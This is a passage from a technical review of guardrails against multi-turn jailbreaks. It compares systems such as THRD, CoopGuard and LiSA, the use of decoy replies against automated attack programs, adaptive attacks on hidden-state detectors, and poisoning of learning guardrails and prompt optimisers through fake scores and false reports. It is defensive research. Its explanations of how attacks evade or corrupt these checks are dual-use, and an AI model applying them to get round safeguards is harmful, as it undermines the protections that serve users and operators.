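Checking each message alone was nearly enough against Tempest but failed badly against X-Teaming, so not every multi-turn attack requires a guardrail that remembers earlier messages. Ma and colleagues also report that over 70% of the attacks were first refused at the second turn or later. This is weaker evidence for tracking history, because the figure includes any attack first refused at an openly harmful third message, which a guardrail could catch without the history.

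Besides history, THRD differs from the other two in that after its first refusal, it refuses every later message in the conversation. XSTest consists of single questions, so it doesn't measure how much this harms honest users. If THRD wrongly refused 1% of harmless messages, independently of one another, it would cut off 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%, of harmless conversations with 20 messages.

### What to carry from turn to turn

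THRD carries forward two verdicts from the previous turn: whether the conversation so far looked malicious (H), and whether the model's last reply might help someone cause harm (E). Each is zero if the answer is no. THRD adds them to the current message's risk score R, which runs from 1 to 5:

F = R + (1 − (R − 1) ÷ 4) × √(αH² + βE²)

where α and β are weights. History counts fully when the current message looks harmless (R = 1) and not at all when the message is already as risky as possible (R = 5). THRD adds a penalty if the total hasn't fallen over three consecutive turns.

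Mishra and colleagues track three other signals: how far the topic has moved from where it began, how much sensitive information the model has revealed, and whether the model is refusing less often. On their five-part test, a simple weighted sum of these signals scored an attack higher than a harmless conversation only 52% of the time, barely better than the 50% expected from guessing. GPT-4o-mini, reading the whole transcript, separated attacks from harmless conversations almost perfectly on their artificial conversations.

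It may therefore be best to carry forward the transcript, but rereading it after every message takes a lot of computation. Albrethsen, Kumar and colleagues (2026) point out in *DeepContext* that this computation grows with the square of the transcript's length in a standard language model. A guardrail could read only the last few messages, but an attacker could then spread the attack over more messages than it reads. DeepContext instead keeps a list of numbers that a small network updates after each message, in under 20 milliseconds. It achieved an F1 score of 0.84, against 0.67 for each of two open guardrails.

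That test may favour DeepContext, because a system that keeps a running state can pick up on length, and the attacks had a median of seven turns while the harmless conversations had a median of four. Mishra and colleagues found an extreme case in CoSafe, a dataset that contrasts gradual attacks with direct ones. Every gradual attack had three user turns and every direct attack had one, so counting turns separated them perfectly.

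### CoopGuard's four agents

*CoopGuard* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a multi-agent guardrail that keeps a state during a conversation. It is meant for a different attacker, who makes a complete jailbreak attempt in every message and changes the wording after each failure. A longer version from August, *Stateful Cooperative Agents Safeguarding LLMs Against Evolving Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026), explicitly excludes attacks that spread their purpose over harmless-looking turns. CoopGuard's results therefore don't show whether it would detect the questions about the library.

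CoopGuard handles each message as follows:

1. The Deferring Agent estimates how suspicious the conversation has become. It can slow an attacker down with delays or vague replies.
2. The Tempting Agent writes a decoy, a reply that seems helpful but contains nothing harmful. It reads its earlier decoys first, so that the new one doesn't contradict them.
3. The Forensic Agent adds the message to a log and summarises the attacker's apparent aims and methods.
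4. The System Agent reads the other agents' output, decides how to respond, and updates the shared state.

The suspicion score at turn t is

Sₜ = σ(sₜ + λsₜ₋₁ + λ²sₜ₋₂ + …)

where sₜ is the suspicion raised by message t alone, λ is a number below 1 that makes older messages count for less, and σ converts the sum to a fixed range. Suppose λ is 0.5 and three messages in a row each score 1. The sum rises from 1 to 1.5 and then to 1.75. If the next message scores 0, the sum falls to 0.875, so one innocent question doesn't clear the attacker's record.

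The shared state hₜ has its own update rule:

hₜ = H(hₜ₋₁, πₜ, Rₜ)

where πₜ is the System Agent's decision and Rₜ is the decoy. In other words, the state records what the guardrail has done and what it has told the attacker.

In the August version, the System Agent chooses from five actions. It is supposed to monitor low-risk messages, delay or misdirect suspicious users, and refuse or escalate when the risk is high. The decoys become more elaborate as an attacker persists.

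CoopGuard's response changes a great deal during a conversation, but its coordination scheme doesn't. In the published algorithm, the same four agents do the same jobs in the same order after every message, and the System Agent always decides. The state changes, and the agents' instructions can too, but the model weights stay fixed. In April, Li and colleagues described rewriting the instructions as optional, for example to switch to another style of decoy. In August, they described it as part of the normal update. The state starts empty in each conversation, so CoopGuard, unlike Hu and Hooi's framework, can't use what it learned from one attacker against the next.

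### How well CoopGuard works

Li and colleagues built a dataset called EMRA from 100 harmful requests. Each comes with one rephrasing by GPT-4 and 50 jailbreak prompts of eight types, such as role-play, for a total of 5,200 messages including the original requests. GPT-4 rated the replies from 1 to 5. A rating of 4 or 5 counted as a successful attack, and a 2 meant that the reply had misled the attacker without giving anything harmful.

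The table gives the ASR for what they call multi-turn attacks.

| Defence | GPT-5 | Gemini-2.5-Pro | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoopGuard | 1.1% | 2.6% | 6.0% |
| GoalPriority (tells the model to put safety first) | 3.0% | 2.8% | 7.0% |
| Self-Reminder (adds a safety reminder) | 4.8% | 4.8% | 6.8% |
| PAT (adds text tuned against attacks) | 7.0% | 15.0% | 15.4% |
| RPO (adds a tuned ending to the prompt) | 7.8% | 13.3% | 17.5% |
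| SecurityLingua (compresses the prompt to expose its intention) | 15.2% | 18.3% | 16.1% |

CoopGuard has the lowest attack success rate (ASR) on all three models, but GoalPriority, a baseline with no agents, comes close on two. Averaged over the three models, the ASR is 3.2% for CoopGuard and 4.3% for GoalPriority. None of the baselines is a multi-agent guardrail or keeps state between messages.

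The multi-turn figures also don't seem to measure whole conversations. Li and colleagues report separate rates for the original requests, the rephrasings and the jailbreak prompts. In 16 of the 18 combinations of defence and model, the multi-turn rate is within 0.1 percentage points of their plain average. For CoopGuard on DeepSeek-V3, the three rates are 0%, 13.8% and 4.2%, which average 6.0%. If an attacker sent all three kinds of message in one conversation and each kind succeeded at its reported rate, at least 13.8% of conversations would contain a successful attack.

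Li and colleagues also prepared the messages in advance, so the messages can't change in response to CoopGuard's replies. This is a serious limitation when testing a system meant to mislead attackers who learn from its replies. CoopGuard did produce misleading replies in 30% to 39% of cases, while no baseline exceeded 7%. Li and colleagues report that CoopGuard made attackers use far more tokens, but they don't explain how its replies could lengthen messages that were already prepared.

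They measured the effect on harmless conversations with MT-Bench-101, a test of ordinary multi-turn dialogue. The average quality score fell from 8.43 to 7.82 with GPT-5, from 8.33 to 7.80 with Gemini-2.5-Pro, and from 9.31 to 7.71 with DeepSeek-V3. They call the loss marginal, which is hard to accept for DeepSeek-V3's drop of 1.6 points.

### What the August version adds

In April, Li and colleagues' main claim was that CoopGuard reduced the ASR by 78.9% compared with other defences. The August version lowers this to 69%, which matches the table, where the five baselines average 10.3% and CoopGuard averages 3.2%. The April version also claimed a 167.9% cut in "attack efficiency", which is impossible for a quantity that can't fall below zero. The August version instead reports an increase of about 199% in the attacker's tokens.

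The April version of the paper lists GPT-4 as the agents' model and the August version lists GPT-5, but every attack success rate in the main results is identical in both, including the error margins. Either one of the listed models is wrong or the August version reuses the old results.

In the new experiments, CoopGuard missed 2% of the attacks in a balanced mixture of attacks and harmless messages, with a false positive rate (FPR) of 9%. In conversations of up to 20 turns, the attack success rate (ASR) against CoopGuard stayed below 2%, while the rates against PAT and RPO rose. A turn took 1.2 to 1.5 seconds.

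Li and colleagues also ran a removal test with five set-ups: no defence, the Tempting Agent alone, the Tempting Agent with the Deferring Agent, the Tempting Agent with the System Agent, and all four agents. Results improved as agents were added, but no set-up removed only the Forensic Agent, so the test doesn't isolate its contribution. They credit the full system's advantage mainly to its shared state, but no set-up kept all four agents and removed that state. A single agent that kept the same records might do as well.

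### Why not simply refuse?

An attacker who keeps trying can get past even a very good guardrail. If each independent attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. When p is 1%, that chance is about 63% for 100 attempts and over 99% for 500. If a better guardrail reduces p to 0.1%, the attacker needs 1,000 attempts to get back to 63%, but a program can easily make that many.

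Real attempts are rarely independent, which changes the chance that one eventually succeeds. The chance is lower if the guardrail recognises the underlying request and blocks every variation for the same reason. It is higher if the attacker learns from each reply, and refusals make this easy. Automated attacks such as PAIR use a language model to score each reply, and "I can't help with that" is a clear sign that the prompt failed and the program should try another. A delay slows each attempt. A convincing decoy can cause the program to stop or to base its next prompts on one that failed.

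### A limit that depends on checking

Soosahabi and Namsani (2026), in *Analyzing Defensive Misdirection Against Model-Guided Automated Attacks on Agentic AI Systems*, work out how much decoys could help. In their model, an attack program sends many prompts, an automated judge picks out the replies that look like successes, and the attacker checks at most K of those properly. The analysis rests on several assumptions:

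- Checking a reply properly is expensive, so the attacker can't check them all.
- The attacker's judge always recognises an ordinary refusal.
- For any given reply, the guardrail's mistakes and the judge's mistakes are independent.
- The program never runs out of prompts with some chance of success.
- In the worst case, every prompt would get a harmful answer if the guardrail let it through.

Let b be the share of harmful answers that the guardrail misses, and m the share of real successes that the attacker's judge misses. With ordinary blocking, each attempt yields a recognised success with probability b(1 − m), so the attacker's chance of at least one recognised success approaches 100% as the number of attempts grows.

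With misdirection, the judge also accepts a share g of the decoys. However many prompts the program sends, the attacker's chance of finding a real success is then at most

1 − (1 + b(1 − m) ÷ (g(1 − b)))⁻ᴷ

Suppose the guardrail misses 1% of harmful answers, and the judge accepts every real success but also 70% of decoys. Out of 10,000 attempts, 100 get a harmful answer and 6,930 get a decoy that the judge accepts, so only 1.4% of the apparent successes are real. An attacker who checks five of them has a 6.9% chance of finding at least one real success.

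The limit comes entirely from the effort of checking. The same number of harmful answers get past the guardrail, and an attacker who could check 100 apparent successes would find a real one about 76% of the time. The formula covers only one cycle of an attack. If cycles were independent, ten cycles with five checks each would give the attacker about a 51% chance of finding a real success. Soosahabi and Namsani accept that the limit doesn't hold where success is easy to confirm, as when an attacker wants a key and can try it.

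### Decoys against attack programs

Soosahabi and Namsani generate decoys that consist of a friendly opening, some harmless text related to the request, and a follow-up question. To write the middle part, they shuffle the words of the user's prompt and have a language model expand the result. They also tried asking a model without refusal training to write misleading answers directly, but it sometimes wrote harmful ones. Six automated judges accepted between 43% and 98% of the decoys as successful attacks.

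They then ran three attack programs on 50 harmful requests each. Llama Guard 3 detected harmful answers, and the system replaced them with a refusal or a decoy. The table shows how many of each program's 50 attacks obtained a harmful answer that passed a final check.

| Attack program | Vicuna-13B, refusals | Vicuna-13B, decoys | Llama 3 without refusal training, refusals | Llama 3 without refusal training, decoys |
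|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| GPTFuzz | 10 | 0 | 10 | 1 |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 3 | 0 | 8 | 0 |

In total, 41 of 300 attacks succeeded against refusals and 1 of 300 against decoys. Much of the difference comes from attack programs that stop at the first apparent success. With Vicuna-13B, GPTFuzz stopped after an average of 6.8 rounds instead of 37.5, usually because it had accepted a decoy.

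An attacker who expects decoys can use a stricter judge. When Soosahabi and Namsani warned PAIR's judge about decoys and had it confirm each success on repeated answers, 2 of 50 attacks succeeded, compared with 5 of 50 against refusals, a difference that could easily be chance. In a separate calculation, they combined six judges and made the rule for accepting a reply stricter. The judges then accepted 8% of decoys instead of 71%, but overlooked 18% of real successes instead of 3%. For a guardrail that misses 5% of harmful answers and an attacker who makes five checks, the stricter rule raised the limit from 29% to 88%.

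### When an honest user gets the decoy

The main objection to misdirection is that a guardrail will sometimes mislead honest users. If 1% of 10,000 messages were attacks, CoopGuard's measured error rates imply that it would flag 98 of the 100 attacks and 891 of the 9,900 harmless messages. Li and colleagues don't report how many of CoopGuard's false positives led to a misleading reply rather than a delay or a refusal.

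Soosahabi and Namsani reply that misdirection affects no more honest users than blocking does, because the same detector triggers both. They are right about the number, but being misled can be worse than being refused, because a user who is refused knows to rephrase the question or ask elsewhere, while one who gets a decoy may believe it. Soosahabi and Namsani acknowledge that they didn't study the effect on honest users, and say that chatbots may still need clear refusals. They consider misdirection better suited to systems in which AI agents deal with one another and there are no human users to confuse.

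ProAct also answers suspected attacks with harmless replies that look like successes, and Ma and colleagues' tests of it give some idea of the side effects. On Qwen2.5-7B, ProAct doubled over-refusal on XSTest and lowered accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, from 92.9% to 79.2%. On Llama-3-8B, over-refusal rose only from 16.0% to 16.8% and accuracy hardly changed. Neither benchmark measures whether users believe false answers.

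A guardrail that follows the conversation could hold back its decoys until several messages had looked suspicious. If false positives were random, a guardrail that wrongly flagged 9% of harmless messages would flag two in a row less than 1% of the time. But they aren't random, and a pharmacist who asks a series of questions about overdoses might look suspicious every time. The pharmacist would then get misleading answers on a subject where a mistake could kill someone.

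## Attackers who adapt, and feedback that cannot be trusted

Most results so far come from attacks that experimenters prepared in advance. Real attackers can study a guardrail and keep changing their methods until one works. If the guardrail learns while in use, they can also try to influence what it learns.

### Fixed tests and adaptive tests

In a fixed test, the experimenter runs a prepared list of attacks and measures how often the guardrail fails on them. In an adaptive test, the attacker designs attacks against one particular guardrail, using knowledge of how it works or its replies to earlier attempts. This shows how hard it is to find a failure.

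Suppose 1,000 wrappers exist and a guardrail misses 20 of them. In a fixed test with 100 wrappers picked at random, about two will succeed, for an ASR of about 2%. An adaptive attacker looks for one of the 20 and then uses it for every request, so nearly all later requests succeed. In October 2025, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues reported in *The Attacker Moves Second* that adaptive attacks got past 12 published defences, most of which had done well on fixed tests.

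A guardrail that learns could do much better in this example. If it learned a perfect rule from the first breach in each wrapper, it would allow only 20 breaches, however many requests the attacker made. But it can learn only from breaches it detects. If it detects 10% of them, each wrapper works about 10 times on average, for a total of 200 breaches. If the attacker can get harmful answers that the guardrail detects only 1% of the time, the total rises to 2,000. An adaptive test of a learning guardrail should therefore leave its memory on and let the attacker try both to breach the guardrail and to hide the breaches.

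### Detectors that read internal signals

*Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tests four existing detectors that look for jailbreaks in a model's internal signals, along with the paper's own detector, MTK. MTK follows a prompt through the model's layers and records how close it stays to stored harmless prompts. The paper assumes an attacker with full access to the model and the detector, access that users of a commercial chatbot don't have.

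The table gives results on Llama2-7B, with each detector set to flag about 5% of ordinary harmless prompts. The last column covers harmless prompts that look harmful, such as a shopkeeper's question about common methods of shoplifting.

| Detector | Standard GCG attacks caught | Adapted attacks caught | Harmful-looking harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| HiddenDetect | 83% | 4% | 6% |
| SaP | 73% | 0% | 3% |
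| GradSafe | 71% | 12% | 9% |
| HSF | 38% | 28% | 32% |
| MTK | 95% | 76% | 2% |

On Vicuna-7B, the four existing detectors caught practically none of the adapted attacks, while MTK caught 85%. But MTK's developers chose the attacks on it, and someone else might find a stronger one.

Zhang and colleagues didn't test MAAG, but their results are relevant to it. MAAG's memory check compares hidden states at a single layer, the one where stored attacks and stored harmless prompts differ most. Zhang and colleagues argue that when a detector monitors only one layer, an attacker is free to work in the others. Leng and colleagues expect new jailbreaks to produce hidden states that closely resemble those of harmless prompts, and they added the two agents partly for that reason. An attacker would have to mislead the agents as well as the memory check.

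An operator could make a detector stricter in response to adapted attacks, but some detectors already flag too many harmless prompts. SelfDefend, which has a second language model check the prompt, caught 99% of the standard attacks but flagged 55% of the harmless prompts that look harmful. Zhang and colleagues write that most detectors flagged far more of these prompts than of ordinary ones. Their results clearly show this for four of the seven existing detectors they compared, while two flagged slightly fewer.

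They also retrained the seven detectors with extra prompts of this kind, labelled harmless. All seven then flagged fewer of these prompts, but six also caught fewer jailbreaks. SaP's detection rate fell from 73% to 41%. SelfDefend, the exception, still caught 99% of jailbreaks, and its false positive rate fell to 26%.

### Adaptive tests of multi-agent guardrails

Multi-agent guardrails have faced few adaptive tests. The table shows what their main experiments used.

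| Guardrail | Attacks in the main experiments | Did the attacks respond to the guardrail? |
|---|---|---|
| AutoDefense | Fixed wrappers | No |
| AegisLLM | Attacks that worked well on the undefended model | No |
| MAAG | Prompts generated on five open models | No |
| CoopGuard | Messages prepared in advance | No |
| *Adversarial-Test-Driven Multi-Agent LLM Defense* | Attacks by an agent that reads the guardrail's prompts, then a fixed wrapper | During development, but not in the main comparison |
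| Hu and Hooi's framework | Streams of prompts from known attack families, plus a combined-wrapper attack | Only the combined-wrapper attack |

MAAG's tests include GCG and PAIR, which revise their prompts automatically, but Leng and colleagues generated the prompts on the models without MAAG in front of them. The attacks had therefore adapted to the models and not to the guardrail.

Hu and Hooi report that their framework remained robust when they combined wrappers to stop it from finding the right rule. This is better evidence than a fixed test alone, but it covers only one strategy, which the developers chose. That strategy targets the choice of rules. An attacker could instead try to prevent a breach from producing a rule, or to make the framework learn a bad one.

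Two tests outside this group came closer to what real attackers do. Anthropic paid people to attack its classifiers, and Soosahabi and Namsani ran attack programs against their decoys, giving one of the programs advance information about the decoys. Neither system was a multi-agent guardrail, so it is still unknown how much protection most of the systems in the table would provide against an attacker who adapts to them.

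### What strangers can teach a guardrail

A guardrail that learns in use changes in response to text that strangers write. This can go wrong even if nobody intends it.

A guardrail can't adapt to a breach that it fails to detect. In Hu and Hooi's framework, the model that runs the agents also judges whether each answer was harmful, so a weak model has to recognise its own failures. This judge reads the attacker's prompt together with the answer, so the wrapper can mislead it too. Hu and Hooi measured their results with a different model, so that the framework didn't grade itself. That model had an easier task, because its instructions named the attacker's harmful goal, which the guardrail isn't told in use. If the guardrail's own judge scores a harmful answer 6 out of 10 instead of 7, the memory isn't updated and the wrapper keeps working.

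A guardrail can also store a harmless input as an attack. Suppose the judge gives a 7 to a crime story that describes a burglary in some detail. The framework may then write a rule against layered stories and apply it to other novelists' requests. Hu and Hooi acknowledge that misjudgments by the framework's own models can occasionally cause over-refusal, and that the framework has no explicit procedure for removing rules or settling conflicts between them. MAAG's short-term memory offers little protection against such mistakes, because the agents that make them also decide what moves out of it.

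An attacker can cause such errors deliberately, and the possible damage depends on what the memory can contain. Hu and Hooi's rules can only make the framework refuse. It answers by default, and the stricter of two conflicting rules applies. A planted rule would therefore mainly make it refuse more, although useless rules could also displace useful ones, since the framework retrieves at most two. MAAG stores harmless prompts as well as attacks, so a planted entry could make a later attack look safe. These are inferences from the two designs. Leng and colleagues don't test deliberate corruption of the memory.

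### Corrupted feedback in prompt optimisation

The best evidence on deliberate corruption comes from prompt optimisers, a related kind of system. A prompt optimiser is a language model that rewrites another model's instructions after reading a batch of its answers and a score for each. *Are My Optimized Prompts Compromised?* (Zhao, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) examined what attackers could do to this process. It tested prompt optimisers for a general assistant, not guardrail memories.

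They started with the instruction "You are a helpful assistant" and had GPT-4.1 revise it 50 times, using harmful requests and a score for helpfulness. After each revision, they measured the ASR on 300 other harmful requests. The table gives the highest ASR after any revision and its increase over the starting value, both on a scale from 0 to 1.

| What the attacker did | Highest ASR | Increase |
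|---|---|---|
| Submitted harmful requests | 0.05 | −0.02 |
| Replaced the helpfulness scores with scores for harm | 0.54 | 0.48 |
| Added fake scores to the requests | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| Added fake scores, with 90% of the requests from a mostly harmless collection | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| Added fake scores, against an optimiser with a simple defence | 0.15 | 0.07 |

Harmful requests alone did no damage, because the optimiser responded to the first batch by instructing the model to put safety first. Manipulated scores, however, raised the attack success rate (ASR) by 0.48, so about 144 more of the 300 harmful requests succeeded. The newer GPT-5.1 started out safer, with an ASR of 0.01, but manipulated scores still raised it to 0.24.

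An attacker has to break into the scoring system to replace the real scores. Adding fake scores is easier because they are part of the user's own message, and the optimiser treats them as real feedback. The defence marks where each message begins and ends. It cut the increase in ASR from 0.23 to 0.07 without lowering helpfulness scores, but ASR still roughly doubled with the defence in place.

An operator can also create the problem without any tampering. When Zhao and colleagues rewarded correctness instead of helpfulness, harmful requests alone raised the attack success rate by 0.18. They suggest that the helpfulness score had protected the system because it also partly measured safety.

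Each experiment was run only once. The reported results are for the worst of 50 revisions, but an operator who tested each version could reject the bad ones. Most of the experiments used only harmful requests. The row with mostly harmless requests is closer to ordinary traffic.

A guardrail memory differs from these optimisers in important ways, so the figures don't carry over to it. But both learn from strangers' text and a judgment about that text. The results suggest an operator should protect the judgment first and keep it clearly separate from anything a user can write.

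### How LiSA decides what to trust

Kim and colleagues designed LiSA (May 2026) for feedback that is scarce and sometimes wrong. It guards AI agents that handle private data and use tools. A base model decides whether to allow or refuse each action, and LiSA gives it a memory built from users' corrections. The base model's weights never change. LiSA works as follows:

1. Users report some of the base model's mistakes and give the verdict that they think was right.
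2. At the end of the day, a stronger model reads the new reports and writes up to three general policies. Each recommends "allow" or "refuse". One policy, for example, allows people in confidential jobs to share public information.
3. LiSA merges policies that closely resemble each other and adds up the reports for and against them.
4. If similar past cases have opposite verdicts, LiSA writes narrow local rules that list how the cases differ. For example, coworkers may share information to coordinate routine work, but not a client's insurance details without a clear need to know.
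5. For each new action, LiSA retrieves at most two general policies and two local rules. It withholds any general policy that lacks enough evidence. If nothing remains, the base model decides without help.

A simple way to rate a policy would be the share of reports that support it, but a policy with one report in its favour would then score 100%. LiSA instead treats the policy's true accuracy as unknown and assumes at first that every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely. After s reports for the policy and c against it, its confidence score is

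confidence = the 5th percentile of Beta(1 + s, 1 + c)

where Beta is the standard probability distribution for an unknown rate. Given the reports and the starting assumption, there is a 95% chance that the true accuracy is above this score. With no reports against the policy, the formula simplifies to 0.05^(1 ÷ (s + 1)). LiSA uses a policy only if its score is at least 0.55.

| Reports for the policy, none against | Share in favour | Confidence | Does LiSA use it? |
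|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0.22 | No |
| 2 | 100% | 0.37 | No |
| 3 | 100% | 0.47 | No |
| 4 | 100% | 0.549 | No |
| 5 | 100% | 0.61 | Yes |

A report against the policy raises the requirement. With one against, LiSA needs about seven in favour, and with five against, about 15.

The score can overstate the support for a new policy because the count behind it starts with every report from that day that has the same verdict, whether or not the report concerns the policy's subject. If users send five reports on one day and all of them ask for "allow", a new policy that recommends "allow" can pass the threshold at once, even if only one of the reports is relevant.

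LiSA may also count a report more than once, because it adds up the evidence when it merges policies from the same batch. The policy on public information ended with 170 reports for it and 2 against, though the longest simulation had only 500 cases and produced reports only for mistakes. Some double counting is therefore likely.

### Results with false reports

Kim and colleagues simulated 5 or 10 days of use on two tests of privacy decisions and one of harmful tasks for AI agents. Each day, a guardrail judged 50 or 60 cases and received a report on every mistake. To simulate bad feedback, they reversed the verdict in a random 10% or 20% of the reports. The table gives the average F1 score on separate test cases after the last day, with Gemini-3.1-flash-lite as the base model.

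| Method | What it stores | No false reports | 10% false | 20% false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No learning | Nothing | 0.818 | 0.818 | 0.818 |
| AGrail | Checklists | 0.857 | 0.846 | 0.832 |
| Synapse | Individual cases | 0.891 | 0.878 | 0.863 |
| ReasoningBank | General policies | 0.936 | 0.882 | 0.857 |
| LiSA | General policies and local rules | 0.962 | 0.933 | 0.917 |

When 20% of reports were false, LiSA kept 69% of its improvement over the base model, while ReasoningBank kept 33%. A general policy applies one report to many later cases, so it also spreads any mistake in that report. Synapse, which stores cases separately, learned less from good reports but kept 62% of its improvement. Kim and colleagues adapted Synapse and ReasoningBank for this comparison, since both were built for other tasks.

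A further experiment shows that the evidence requirement explains much of LiSA's advantage. With the same memory and 20% false reports, LiSA scored 0.854 when it used every policy it retrieved, 0.883 when it rated policies by their share of favourable reports, and 0.917 when it used the full confidence score.

Random errors are much easier to resist than an organised attack. If 20% of reports are false and the errors are independent, the chance that five reports are all false is 0.2⁵, or about 1 in 3,000. But one person with five accounts can send five false reports whenever they like. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that real reports may be correlated or wrong in a consistent direction, but they didn't test this. An operator could combine LiSA's score with a limit, like Uber's, on how many examples one source can contribute.

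The evidence requirement also doesn't cover the local rules. A single report can create one if it disagrees with an earlier report on a similar case. The base model is given the rule from the start, along with the number of reports that support and contradict it. Kim and colleagues don't filter these rules because a filter would remove the warnings about borderline cases that the rules are meant to provide. The local rules are therefore the least protected part of the memory, although they contribute the most to accuracy. In tests without false reports, removing them lowered LiSA's score from 0.962 to 0.931, more than any other single change.

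User reports are a poor source of information about jailbreaks because someone who has just jailbroken a chatbot has no reason to complain, unlike someone whose private data has leaked. An operator who relied on these reports would hear mostly from people who were wrongly refused and from attackers who falsely claimed to have been. To detect breaches, the guardrail would still need a judge that reads the answers, with the weaknesses such judges have.

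### What caution costs

Without false reports, the evidence requirement did not lower LiSA's last-day score, which was 0.962 with the requirement and 0.959 without it. Scores also varied about half as much between runs with the requirement. But last-day scores don't measure how many mistakes LiSA made while its policies still lacked the required evidence.

The wait could let many jailbreaks through. As the earlier example of 100 attacks showed, a guardrail that needs several breaches to learn each wrapper gains little unless attackers reuse the same wrappers many times. If it must detect five breaches to learn a rule but detects only 10% of them, about 50 attacks using the same wrapper will succeed before it learns the rule.

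An operator can set different evidence requirements for policies that refuse and policies that allow. With a threshold of 0.2 for refusals, LiSA would use a new refusal policy after one uncontradicted report. With a threshold of 0.8 for permissions, it would need 13 such reports before using a new permission policy. The guardrail would then react quickly to a breach and be hard to make more lenient, but a single false report could make it refuse legitimate work. Kim and colleagues offer separate thresholds as an option but don't claim to have shown that they control this trade-off. In their simulations, the policies that survived often reached high confidence within days, so changing the thresholds revealed little.
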